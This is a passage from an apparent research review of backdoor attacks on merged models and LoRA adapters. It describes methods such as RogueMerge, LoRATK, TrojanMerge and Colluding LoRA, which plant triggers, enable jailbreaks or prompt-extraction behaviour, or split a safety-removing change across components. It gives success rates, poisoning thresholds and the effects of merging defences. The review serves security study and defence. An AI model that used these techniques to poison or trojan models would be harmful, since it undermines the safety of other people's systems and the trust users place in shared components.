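Backdoor vectors can also reinforce one another. The effect was strong between vectors made with different random seeds or with the patch in a different corner, and weaker between those aimed at different classes or tasks. Pawlak and colleagues used this by merging several backdoor vectors into one, keeping only the weights that all of them changed in the same direction, and adding the result to the attacker's component. In the ten-model CIFAR100 merges, this raised BadMerging's success from 27% to 97%. A control that kept an equal number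 of randomly chosen weights reached only 36%, so the agreement between the vectors mattered.

The method also worked for BadNets, whose injected trigger normally stops working after a merge. In merges of six models for the same task, its success rate rose from less than 1% to 100%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. With ten models, the success rate reached only 12% for CIFAR100 and 29% for ImageNet100. An attacker therefore does not need a weakness in the base model, at least in small merges.

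### From image classifiers to language models

Unlike a CLIP classifier, which makes one choice from a fixed list of classes, a language model makes a long series of choices that each depend on the previous ones. Attacks on merged language models therefore have to cope with small disturbances early in an answer, which can derail the rest. However, the attacker can target the same output for every task, and so doesn't need to guess the classes in somebody else's model.

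In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor that made a model print a particular word whenever a rare two-letter word appeared in the prompt. They started from what they call shadow data, a handful of small public datasets unrelated to the other components' tasks. Training one model on a clean copy of these data and another on a poisoned copy gave them a backdoor vector not tied to any single task. They thinned out this vector, enlarged it, added it to the base model and then trained the result on the component's intended task.

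The main tests merged three components, one each for recognising paraphrases, checking whether a sentence answers a question and detecting hate speech in tweets. The base models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, have 7 or 8 billion parameters. With task arithmetic, the backdoor worked every time on every task and model. With three other merging methods, it worked at least 89% of the time. In Llama-3-8B with task arithmetic, the merged model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.4% on the attacker's own task and by no more than one percentage point on the others. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged components grew from two to six.

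Yuan and colleagues also report that BadMerging never worked on language models, even before merging. This is a weak test of BadMerging, because they left out the search for a trigger that already affects the base model. LoBAM did better. In Llama-3-8B, however, it had to enlarge the backdoor so much that the uploaded model gave no correct answers on its own task, and nobody who tried that model would have merged it.

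Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a wider range of harms in *RogueMerge*, whose first author also led the BadMerging work. They trained components to plant a backdoor that makes the merged model print a web address. They also trained components to make the model more likely to obey instructions hidden in a text it was processing (prompt injection), answer harmful requests (jailbreaking) or reveal its operator's confidential instructions (system prompt extraction).

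Their method rehearses the merge during training. It looks for a task vector Δ that solves

min over Δ of E_λ [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of L(θ_pre + λΔ + ε) ]

L is large when the merged model fails to do what the attacker wants. E_λ averages over a range of possible merging coefficients. The vector ε represents the influence of the other components, which the attacker doesn't know, and δ limits its size. For each coefficient, the method estimates the most damaging disturbance within that limit and adjusts Δ to withstand it. Training against random disturbances worked much less well, because in a space with billions of dimensions they almost never point in a direction that harms the attack. The limit is reasonable because attack vectors are nearly orthogonal to benign task vectors, which is also why BadMerging could ignore the other components. Their average cosine similarity was −0.01 for the backdoor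 and 0.006 for jailbreaking.

A similar technique makes the attack work on prompts that differ from those in the attacker's training data. With ordinary fine-tuning, the merged model complied with 4% of harmful requests similar to the training examples. Rehearsing the merge raised this to 42%, and preparing for varied prompts raised it to 76%.

The main tests merged Llama-3-8B-based components for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine. The jailbreaking tests also included a component trained for safety, which made the attack harder. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four merging methods. The first number in each cell is for prompts similar to the attacker's training data, and the second is for other prompts.

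| Harm | Honest merge | LoBAM | Merge Hijacking | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 22.5 / 51.9 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Prompt injection | 29.5 / 34.6 | 42.3 / 44.4 | 43.3 / 42.0 | 48.3 / 47.3 |
| Jailbreaking | 2.0 / 27.0 | 18.5 / 53.5 | 3.8 / 40.8 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8 / 8.0 | 39.8 / 39.4 | 16.3 / 20.6 | 78.0 / 78.9 |

The gain for prompt injection is small, partly because an attack counts as a success only if the model carries out the hidden instruction correctly. The rates rose to 57% and 56.5% in the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B.

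Of the four harms, only the backdoor needs a trigger. The other three appear whenever someone sends the right kind of prompt, so they are about as easy to find as an accidental loss of safety. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that an attacker could hide the same behaviour behind a trigger. Tests of ordinary skills would not help find a trojaned component, because merged models containing one scored slightly better on average than those without.

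The zeros for Merge Hijacking contradict the results of Yuan and colleagues, who found success rates of 89% or more. The merges in the original tests mostly handled short classification tasks, while RogueMerge's components produce longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues did find that their attack weakened as the target output got longer. But it also worked at least 93% of the time in their tests on mathematics and programming, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation. Researchers generally spend more effort tuning their own attack than a rival's, which probably explains part of the low scores for older attacks in each of these papers. The high scores are better evidence, since they show that somebody got the attack to work.

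### Merging choices that weaken the attacks

A smaller coefficient weakens every attack of this type, but it also reduces what the component contributes. When Yuan and colleagues gave the trojaned component a very small share of the merge, the backdoor mostly failed and the merged model did little better than chance on that component's task. A share of 0.2, below the equal share of one third, was enough for a high success rate. Zhang, He and colleagues tested coefficients from 0.25 to 0.4 and found that attack success declined slightly at the lower end. They set aside values as low as 0.1 because builders rarely use them. That reason holds for task arithmetic, but simple averaging of ten models gives each one a coefficient of 0.1.

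Adding more models helps less than expected from the dilution argument, because task arithmetic's coefficient stays fixed. Increasing the number of tasks from two to eight lowered BadMerging's on-task success from 100% to 92.5% and its off-task success from 97% to 94%. LoBAM still succeeded at least 92% of the time with eight models. RogueMerge's jailbreaking attack weakened more, with success falling from 88% to 64% as the number of components rose to five. The CIFAR100 results show that extra models for the same task offer more protection than extra models for other tasks, but a builder who wants one model with many skills has little reason to include several for the same task.

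No merging method reliably protects against all the attacks. AdaMerging held LoBAM's success rate to between 71% and 90%, but only with the larger CLIP model and fully fine-tuned honest components. With smaller CLIP models, or when the honest contributors also used LoRA, LoBAM succeeded at least 97% of the time despite AdaMerging. Smaller honest updates presumably leave the attacker's component with more relative influence. AdaMerging also did nothing to stop BadMerging.

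DELLA is a variant of DARE that is more likely to drop small weight changes than large ones. It reduced RogueMerge's jailbreaking success on familiar prompts to 54%, compared with 76% to 92% for the other three methods, but made no difference against the backdoor in the same study. Model Breadcrumbs, which removes both the largest and the smallest weight changes, was the most effective of the four methods against Merge Hijacking, but the attack still worked about 90% of the time.

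A merging method can help one attack while hindering another. TIES weakened BadNets more than task arithmetic did. But when Zhang and colleagues used BadMerging's patch with a clean CIFAR100 model, the patch worked on 52% of images after a TIES merge and 18% after task arithmetic. They attribute this difference to TIES leaving the merged model closer to the base model, on which the patch works best.

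Using a slightly different base model gives limited protection. Zhang, He and colleagues designed an attack for Llama-3-8B and merged the result with components derived from a version of that model further trained on astronomy texts. Backdoor success fell from 99% to 84%, while jailbreaking success barely changed.

### How close the tests come to real use

The strongest evidence that these attacks would work outside a laboratory is a small test in which Yuan and colleagues merged their trojaned component with two public mathematics models, one of them from Nvidia. The backdoor worked on 81% of prompts from the paraphrase task and 77% of mathematics problems, well below the 100% in their main experiments, where they trained all the components themselves. In almost every other test, the researchers also trained the honest components, in similar ways and from the same base.

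The language models with published results are all small by current standards, at around 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones would be harder to attack. In CLIP, BadMerging's off-task success was 79% to 88% on the larger image model and 89% to 96% on the smaller one, though on-task success stayed above 94%. Pawlak and colleagues also found the larger model more robust. They suspect this has to do with the trigger's size relative to the squares into which the model divides an image, not with the number of weights. RogueMerge's backdoor worked less often on Qwen-2.5-7B than on Llama-3-8B (73% on familiar prompts instead of 100%), which suggests differences between model families matter too.

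Zhang and colleagues used small image triggers, covering 1% to 1.5% of the picture, but pasted them in digitally at a fixed position. A sticker on a real road sign would appear at different sizes and angles and in different light. The researchers also tested a trigger spread invisibly over the whole image, with success rates of 94.5% to 98.5%. That version would suit an attacker who can upload image files, but it would be hard to use on a physical object.

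The language triggers were rare or invented words, so an attacker would normally have to put them in the model's input. More natural triggers worked less well. In the merged Llama-3-8B, a whole sentence activated Merge Hijacking's backdoor about 87% of the time and a particular grammatical structure about 78%.

The outputs were also simple, such as a fixed word or web address, which makes success easy to count. An attacker would often want something less conspicuous, such as a plausible wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues tested one backdoor of this kind, which made the model reverse its answer on classification tasks. It worked about 96% of the time.

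## Backdoored LoRA adapters, alone and in mixtures

BadMerging and its successors work only if somebody downloads the attacker's model, and few people have a reason to prefer a stranger's model to one from Meta or Alibaba. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls this one of the most common practical objections to backdoor research on language models. Adapters largely avoid it because the user keeps a trusted base model and adds only a small file, advertised as giving better medical answers or the voice of a fictional character, for example.

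Adapters are small and quick to try. An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model, according to *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the LoRATK work. Some programs can swap adapters while the model is running, so a user can try several in a few minutes. Users also expect adapters to come from unknown individuals, because no adapter publisher has the standing that Meta has among makers of base models. Many people run adapters on their own computers. A company that hosts a role-play chatbot can intervene when a user talks about self-harm, but nobody is there to intervene when a tampered character adapter runs on someone's laptop.

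### One backdoor added to many adapters

A poisoned adapter reaches only the people who want the task it was built for, so an attacker who wants to reach many people needs an efficient way to make many adapters. The attacker could train each one on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned data, or train other people's adapters further, but either way would have to repeat the training for every task. LoRATK avoids this repetition. The attacker trains one adapter that contains only the backdoor and adds it to any number of published task adapters by simple arithmetic. The attacker then uploads each result as a new task adapter, which looks to the user like a single ordinary file.

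The backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward layers. Adapter makers can choose which of the model's matrices to change, and many choose either two of the four attention matrices or all the attention and feed-forward matrices. To find out where a backdoor is stored, Liu and colleagues trained one across all the matrices and then deleted parts of the adapter. Deleting the feed-forward updates reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero, while the other deletions made no difference. In the 2024 version, the same deletion had reduced another backdoor's success rate only from 92.5% to 35%, so the feed-forward layers don't always hold the whole backdoor.

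If the task adapter changes only attention matrices, the combined model has

W_attention + ΔW_task

W_feed-forward + ΔW_backdoor

and no matrix receives two updates. Had both adapters changed the same matrix, their updates could have partly cancelled, as in a merge, which could have harmed both the skill and the backdoor. Separate layers prevent this kind of interference, but they are still connected. The feed-forward layers process what the attention layers produce, so the backdoor receives slightly different signals from those it saw in training.

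Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors, which made the model answer harmful requests, insult the user or refuse ordinary requests. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the three backdoors and five types of task adapter, each of which changes a different set of matrices.

| Task | Accuracy with the clean task adapter | Accuracy after LoRATK | Attack success rate |
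|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning (eight test sets) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8 |
| Medical exam questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0 |
| Short programming problems | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6 |

The loss on commonsense questions came mostly from one type of adapter, which changes only the query and key matrices in the attention layers. Its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 75.9%, while the other four types lost about 0.7 percentage points on average. Query-and-key adapters are rare on Hugging Face, so most real adapters would probably lose little on such questions. A user who compared the infected adapter with the original might well notice the nine-point loss in programming, but a user who had never seen the original could not make that comparison. On the commonsense questions, the base model alone scored 70.4%, so even the infected adapter looked like a clear improvement.

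Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on two smaller models, and accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by about one percentage point or less. They had first trained the backdoor adapter on the same commonsense data as the task adapter, which probably helped. With Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 98–99% to 9–10%. The attack also scored 95–96% on Llama-3.2-3B, but that model had refused no more than 2% of the requests beforehand, so the score isn't evidence that the backdoor worked.

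It is less clear how much of LoRATK's success comes from keeping the layers separate. When the backdoor adapter changed the same matrices as the commonsense adapter, average success was 55% instead of 96%. But if the task adapter changes only attention, a matching backdoor has no feed-forward updates, so this comparison changes the backdoor's location as well as the overlap. A fairer test uses a task adapter that changes every matrix, because both versions of the backdoor then overlap with it in the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward-only backdoor still did better, at 95% against 61.5%, although Liu and colleagues also gave it extra weight in that case. Concentrating the backdoor in the feed-forward layers therefore seems to help even when the layers are not separate.

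The averages also combine very different success rates for different backdoors. When both adapters changed only the query and value matrices, the backdoor for answering harmful requests always worked, but the one for insults worked 11% of the time and the one for refusals 14.5%. The test for harmful requests counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so it is the easiest of the three to pass.

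LoRATK was less effective on Mistral-7B, in tests with a different arrangement of triggers. The attack succeeded 83% of the time with commonsense adapters, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% on medical questions and from 34.3% to 19.7% on programming. A variant of the attack still worked about 97% of the time on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so using a somewhat larger model did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, which makes small differences between their results unreliable.

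Liu and colleagues found that an attention adapter with added feed-forward updates has an unusual combination of matrices, which fewer than ten benign adapters for a typical base model share. A hub could reject such files with little effect on honest publishers. However, Liu and colleagues also built a variant that fills in the missing matrices, and it worked just as well on Llama.

Halving the strength of both the task and backdoor updates reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 67%, while accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 84.9% to 86.7%. A user who loads the finished adapter at half strength gets the same effect. But about two in three attacks would still succeed, and the weaker setting might reduce accuracy on other tasks.

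### How much poisoned data is enough

Lelle measured what share of the training data must be poisoned to create a backdoor in the adapter described earlier, which filters out attempts to hijack a chatbot. The clean training set had 546 messages. Lelle added hijacking attempts that began with the trigger phrase and were labeled "harmless", then trained adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

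| Poisoned examples added | As a share of the clean set | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation across three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% | (single run) |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 9 points |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56% | 6 points |
| 22 | 4.0% | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 4.2% | 92% | 2 points |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100% | (single run) |

Ordinary accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.4% for all these numbers of poisoned examples, so the usual accuracy test gave no warning.

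With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, the result depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Lelle attributes this to some hijacking attempts working better as poisoned examples than others. That is plausible, but the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate the three causes. The variation matters little to an attacker who trains the adapter and can test it before publishing, but it matters more to someone who plants poisoned examples in an honest developer's training data and may get only one attempt.

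The 4.2% threshold applies to one small model and one dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, five poisoned examples (0.9%) produced a 58% success rate, and 15 were enough for the backdoor to work reliably. Lelle didn't vary the size of the clean dataset, so it is unclear whether the share of poisoned examples matters or just their number. In the 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues, poisoned data amounting to 1% to 2% of the ordinary training data, or 200 to 400 examples, was enough to backdoor a programming adapter trained on about 20,000 examples. The infected adapter made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. Liu and colleagues used far more poisoned examples than Lelle needed, but the attacks are too different for an exact comparison.

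The adapter's rank also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters reached 53%, while rank-16 and rank-32 adapters reached 100%. All were about equally accurate on ordinary messages, so the rank-8 adapters had enough capacity for the task but apparently less left over for the backdoor.

### Why other RFC citations also work

Lelle's trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a Request for Comments, one of the numbered documents that describe how the internet works. Lelle then tried 42 phrases in front of the hijacking attempts to see which others would activate the backdoor. These are the averages for an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples.

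| Text before the hijacking attempt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The original trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Other standards, such as ISO, with a section number | 17% |
| Other standards without a section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter mostly responded to the token "RFC" followed by a number. Lelle had expected a small adapter to learn a more general pattern, such as the name of an authority followed by a section number. An ISO citation would then have worked nearly as well as an RFC citation.

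The training data can explain this. "RFC" was enough to separate the poisoned messages from the rest. No training example combined a different RFC number with the label "hijacking attempt", so the model could fit the data without learning the exact document number or section. Nothing in the data taught it to treat ISO like RFC either. Still, the 17% for other standards is well above the 3% for random phrases, so a little of the effect carried over.

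As Lelle added more poisoned examples, the backdoor responded more often to RFC citations other than the exact trigger. With 20 examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations with sections worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%.

A broad trigger is unlikely to expose this adapter's backdoor. If an ordinary message mentions an RFC, the backdoor makes the filter label it harmless, which is correct anyway. The filter makes an error only when the message is also a hijacking attempt. To find the backdoor, someone checking the filter would have to add RFC citations to hijacking attempts, and ISO citations would rarely reveal it (see the detection section).

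The focus on "RFC" did not carry over to other models and triggers. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same phrase, responded to the phrase's first word. Phrases beginning with a lowercase "per" activated the backdoor 90% of the time, and other phrases 5%. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, the adapter learned a combination of several words and did not respond to any of the other types of phrase. This trigger also worked less reliably, averaging 79% with 25 poisoned examples. Testers therefore have to check a backdoor's response to related phrases for each model and trigger.

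Lelle's results agree with LoRATK about the feed-forward layers. Overwriting the output of one feed-forward matrix in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, while doing the same to the value matrix in the attention layers had little effect.

### Starting from somebody else's adapter

LoRATK adds the same backdoor to every task adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead tailors the backdoor to one published adapter, without access to its training data. The attacker uses a language model to write suitable questions, has the published adapter answer them, and turns some of the results into poisoned examples. With these, the attacker trains a second adapter whose backdoor is strong but easy to set off by accident.

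The last step blends the two adapters. A LoRA update of rank r passes its signal through r intermediate values, and Chen and colleagues measure how much the published adapter's answers change when they rescale each one. They then set every weight to

w = s·w_clean + (1 − s)·w_poisoned

with a larger s for the values that matter most to the task. If a weight is 0.5 in the clean adapter and 0.1 in the poisoned one, s = 0.8 gives 0.42 and s = 0.4 gives 0.26. The backdoor thus goes mainly where the original adapter has least to lose.

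The aim is to reduce the false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the attacker's behaviour. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate followed by the false-trigger rate, both in per cent.

| Published adapter | Adding a poisoned adapter | Further training on poisoned data | Causal-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety judge | 54.7 / 19.6 | 82.4 / 14.9 | 82.4 / 6.8 |
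| Chatbot | 64.0 / 38.6 | 86.3 / 78.2 | 78.2 / 34.5 |
| Personal-data remover | 30.8 / 2.5 | 83.6 / 60.9 | 76.6 / 18.2 |
| Medical adviser | 21.1 / 8.9 | 64.3 / 60.1 | 67.1 / 33.8 |

The attack made far fewer mistakes than further training did, and performance on the original tasks fell by at most 1.4 points. The safety judge's false-trigger rate was close to the clean adapter's 4.7%. The chatbot and the medical adviser still misbehaved on about a third of the inputs that lacked the trigger, often enough to be noticeable. Their triggers were topics (Joe Biden and basketball players), which have less definite boundaries than a fixed sentence.

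Plain addition worked only 21% to 64% of the time here, far below LoRATK's results on Llama. One likely reason is that three of the four adapters change only two attention matrices, so the added backdoor apparently had no feed-forward updates. The fourth, the chatbot adapter, includes feed-forward layers and had the highest success rate. The tasks and triggers also differ from those in LoRATK, so this is only a partial explanation. The causal-guided attack succeeded with the attention-only adapters, so a backdoor can work without feed-forward updates.

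*JailbreakLoRA* deals with adapters that offer several skills. Its premise is that earlier attacks focused on success rates and neglected the skills that make people download an adapter. When one adapter is trained on several tasks and an attack, these largely unrelated goals interfere with one another, so *JailbreakLoRA* tries to preserve both the skills and the attack. LoRATK's drop in programming performance suggests that this is difficult.

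MasqLoRA, the attack in *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), uses a LoRA adapter to backdoor image generators. The attacker trains the adapter on a small number of pairs, each matching a trigger word with a target picture. With the adapter loaded, the generator produces the attacker's chosen content when the trigger word appears in a request and otherwise behaves normally. The attack's highest success rate was 99.8%. Tests that look for suspicious text would miss the harmful output because it is a picture.

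All these attacks leave the user's base model unchanged, but the user may quantize it to save memory. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that behaves well with the full-precision model and misbehaves only after the model is quantized. Testing an adapter on a different version of the base model from the one in use can therefore miss a backdoor.

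### Summed mixtures

In LoRATK, the attacker combines the adapters and can check the result before publishing it. In a mixture of LoRAs, the user chooses the other adapters and their strengths after the attacker has finished, so LoRATK's 96% is a poor guide to what happens there.

A few experiments come closer, and in all of them the backdoor weakened but survived. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

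| Backdoored adapter | What it was combined with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming adapter, 2024 version of LoRATK | A clean mathematics adapter | 85 | 55 |
| Medical adapter, LoRATK | An adapter trained for safety | 99.6 | 90.6 |
| Programming adapter, LoRATK | An adapter trained for safety | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| MasqLoRA, hidden object | Other image adapters, four in all | 99.8 | 91.6 |
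| MasqLoRA, hidden style | Other image adapters, four in all | 81.4 | 65.5 |

In the LoRATK tests, the safety adapter made up 40% of the mixture, which reduced the backdoored adapter to 60% of its strength, but the backdoor in the programming adapter hardly weakened. Adding adapters also damages their intended functions. In the MasqLoRA tests, a score for how well pictures matched their descriptions fell from 31.2 to 27.3 with the hidden object and from 30.6 to 23.4 with the hidden style. Adding more adapters is therefore not a reliable way to remove a backdoor, because the useful behaviour may disappear first.

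Summing adapters can also produce harmful behavior that none of them shows alone. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates this with two image adapters, and Colluding LoRA, covered in the next section, does so with language models.

### Routed mixtures

Searches of the research literature up to early December 2026 found no attack tested on a routed mixture of LoRAs. What follows is therefore an inference from how routing works and from the results for summed adapters.

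A summed adapter acts on every token, while a routed one acts only where the router selects it. If the router chooses one adapter per request and runs it at full strength, then roughly

attack success ≈ P(adapter chosen, given the trigger) × P(backdoor works when the adapter runs alone)

If an adapter's backdoor works 99% of the time when the adapter is used alone, and the router selects that adapter for 30% of requests containing the trigger, the backdoor would succeed on about 30% of those requests. No other adapter dilutes the backdoor when the router selects its adapter. If the router instead blends two adapters with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each adapter's update shrinks as it does in a sum, and the results for summed adapters become relevant again.

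Routing should give little protection when the trigger appears in a question on the backdoored adapter's own subject. For example, a router that works properly will send medical questions to a medical adapter, including those that contain the trigger. Attacks on other subjects should be harder, since a programming question would normally go to a different adapter. If the adapters were summed instead, the medical adapter would act on that question too. The outcome is even harder to predict when the router chooses an adapter for each token, because it might send the trigger to one adapter and the words of the answer to another.

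The type of router also matters. According to *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026), some methods compare the request with the data used to train each adapter, while Arrow examines the adapters' weights and chooses again at every layer. LoRAHub and AdapterSoup select adapters for a task but then combine them into one, so in terms of backdoors they are closer to summing adapters than to routing between them. *LoRASpace* (2026) lets the user switch between fixed and input-dependent weights for the same set of adapters, so the results of a safety test in one mode may not hold in the other.

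In *LoRAWeaver* (2026), the router records the typical direction in which each adapter shifts the model's internal signals on some sample text. For a new request, it picks the adapters whose shifts best match their recorded directions. The router needs no training, so an operator can add adapters while the system is running. With both LoRAWeaver and Arrow, the router's choice depends partly on weights that the adapter's publisher controls, so a malicious publisher might be able to shape those weights to make the router pick the adapter more often.

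The nearest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes attacks in which a trigger redirects tokens to chosen experts, but in some of them the attacker alters the router, which an adapter's publisher normally can't do. The MOEVIL attack by Kim and colleagues is closer to the adapter case, because the attacker supplies only an expert and trains it so that a router built later will tend to select it. Nobody appears to have tried this with a LoRA adapter.

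## Components that are safe alone and unsafe together

In BadMerging and LoRATK, one component carries the whole backdoor, so a thorough enough test of that component could in principle find it. An attacker can also split harmful behaviour between two components so that it appears only when a builder combines them.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise one weight of a merged model by 1 and expects the builder to average two models. The attacker adds 5 to that weight in one model and subtracts 3 from it in the other. The average change is (5 − 3)/2 = +1, although neither model contains a change of +1.

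Each change consists of the intended +1 and a disguise, which is +4 in one model and −4 in the other. With equal shares, the disguises cancel. If the builder gives the models shares of x and 1 − x instead, the merged change is

x(1 + 4) + (1 − x)(1 − 4) = 1 + 4(2x − 1)

Merging the two models in a 60:40 split gives a total change of 1.8. A 90:10 split gives 4.2, most of which is leftover disguise. Other ways of merging still cancel the disguises but shrink the intended change. Adding both task vectors with a coefficient of 0.3 reduces it to 0.6, and averaging the two models with an unaltered third reduces it to 0.67.

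A real attacker does this with millions of weights and chooses the disguises so that each model still refuses harmful requests or classifies images correctly. In composition-triggered attacks, combining the components is enough to cause harm. Other attacks also need a trigger in the input, which makes them much harder to find in the finished model.

### Attacks that need only the combination

In TrojanMerge, Li and colleagues first estimate which part of a model's feed-forward weights makes it refuse harmful requests. Subtracting this part, ΔW, from a single model would make it comply, but anyone who tested that model would notice. They therefore subtract a different alteration from each of two models, ΔU₁ from one and ΔU₂ from the other, and require that

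(ΔU₁ + ΔU₂)/2 = ΔW

A builder who averages the two models therefore subtracts ΔW without knowing it. Among the pairs that meet this condition, the method looks for one that disturbs the separate models least. When a model reads a harmful request, the alteration should change the length of its internal signal but not the direction, so that the model still treats the request as one to refuse. For example, a signal of (4, 2) could become (2, 1), but not (2, 4). Another term in the calculation protects the model's general skills.

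The table gives harmfulness scores on AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests, before and after the attack. Each merge combines the two models above it.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 3.1 → 26.3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 25.0 → 23.1 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 |
| Merge of the two | 1.9 → 71.9 | 3.1 → 81.0 | 24.0 → 85.4 |

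The merged models clearly became dangerous. The paper's summary describes a rise from 1.9% to 85.4%, but the first figure is Llama 2's starting point and the second is Mistral's end point. Li and colleagues write that the altered models stay about as safe as the originals, but their results support this for only three of the six. The other three, both Llama 2 models and the Llama 3 chat model, became far more likely to answer harmful requests. One likely reason is that the method requires the two alterations to add up exactly but only tries to preserve each model's safety.

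Anyone with the original models could easily spot these changes. But the attacker could present an altered model as a new fine-tune, with no earlier version for comparison. A score in the twenties would then not look like sabotage, since the unaltered Mistral models scored 22% and 25%.

The alterations also lowered the six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by between 5 and 16 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this loss minimal, but the two Mistral models, whose safety had hardly changed, fell from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%. In each family, at least one of the two models therefore changed noticeably on either the safety test or MMLU.

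*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes an attack that is much better hidden than TrojanMerge. It uses two adapters, one that makes a model write in the style of Shakespeare and one that improves its mathematics. The attacker trains them together, alternating between loading each one alone and loading both. With one adapter loaded, the model must do that adapter's task and refuse harmful requests. With both loaded, it must answer harmful requests and still handle ordinary ones sensibly. The adapters may be better hidden because this training can produce any pair of updates that works, while TrojanMerge fixes in advance what the two alterations must add up to.

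On AdvBench requests not used in training, the separate adapters often had an attack success rate of 0%. Together they reached 98.2% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen2.5-7B, though a second automatic grader put the Qwen result at 91.1%. On HarmBench, a harder collection of harmful requests, the combined rates were lower, probably because the attack was trained on AdvBench requests. The separate adapters' rates stayed close to the base model's there too.

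Ordinary use showed no sign of a problem either. The models refused only 0.4% to 3.0% of harmless requests, whether they had one adapter or both, and their MMLU scores barely changed. Each adapter also did what a user would expect from its description. The claim that the parts look harmless is therefore much better supported here than for TrojanMerge.

The harm depends on this particular pair. Combining either adapter with a clean programming adapter did not cause the jump in harmful answers, which rules out the explanation that adding any two adapters damages the model's safety training.

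### Other coefficients and extra components

Li and colleagues' results partly show the attack at its most effective, because where the paper doesn't name the merging settings, they tried several and kept the most harmful. The scores then ranged from 61% to 88% across four merging methods.

Their tests of individual settings were less favourable to the attacker. They scaled the weighted average of the two task vectors by a factor of up to 1. The merged Llama 3 model answered 20% of harmful requests at a factor of 0.4, compared with 81% at a factor of 1. Harmfulness rose sharply at around 0.6, which is the factor that would correspond to merging two models with task arithmetic's usual coefficient of 0.3 each. A builder who used that coefficient might or might not get a dangerous model.

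Merging the models in unequal shares also weakened the attack. The merged Mistral model answered 85% of harmful requests with a 60:40 split but 47% with a 90:10 split, as expected if the disguises no longer cancelled. DARE should also disrupt the cancellation, because it might delete the +4 from one model and keep the −4 in the other. When DARE dropped 80% of the changes, the merged Llama 3 model's score fell to 14%. The Mistral model still scored at least 63% at every drop rate tested, so DARE is not a dependable defence.

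Li and colleagues tested only merges of two altered models. By the arithmetic above, adding an unaltered third model with an equal share would leave about two thirds of the intended change. That is close to the level at which the attack began to work, so adding the model would probably weaken the attack without reliably stopping it.

Li and colleagues also tried the safety-guided merging method of Hammoud and colleagues, which uses example requests to choose each model's share of the merge. It gave one altered model almost the whole share and the other almost none. Li and colleagues count this as a success for the attack because the method failed to combine the models. But the builder would end up with essentially one of the altered models, which are much safer alone than merged. Losing the benefit of merging is a smaller problem than getting a model that answers most harmful requests.

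In *Colluding LoRA*, the user adds both adapters at full strength. The researchers also mapped how likely the model was to produce harmful text as the two strengths varied. The dangerous area extended some way around full strength, so small adjustments would probably not make the combination safe. However, this evidence comes from calculated probabilities, and we can infer little from it about a user who runs both adapters at 0.3. The researchers paired the clean programming adapter with only one of the two colluding adapters at a time, so that test doesn't show what happens when a third component is added to both.

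The attack also worked when the researchers split it among three or four adapters. Individually, the adapters were slightly safer when the attack used three instead of two, but adding a fourth made almost no further difference. Each additional adapter also makes a user less likely to load the whole set.

### Attacks that also need a trigger

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MergeBackdoor in *From Purity to Peril*. In this attack, a trigger has no effect on either of two models but controls the output of the model made by merging them. The attacker trains both models together while repeatedly simulating the merge. The training updates both models so that each answers correctly even when the trigger is present, while their simulated merge gives the attacker's answer to the same inputs.

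The experiments covered image classifiers, text classifiers and two 7-billion-parameter language models, using twelve datasets. One test merged a classifier of satellite images with a classifier of road signs. Before merging, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than random guessing would, or about one time in ten for a model with ten classes. After merging, it produced that answer almost every time.

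Changing the merge coefficients offers little protection against MergeBackdoor. Wang and colleagues report that the backdoor kept working at the settings that left the merged classifiers accurate on ordinary inputs, and that it survived when they added more models. The attacker must supply both models in the pair but does not need to control everything else in the merge.

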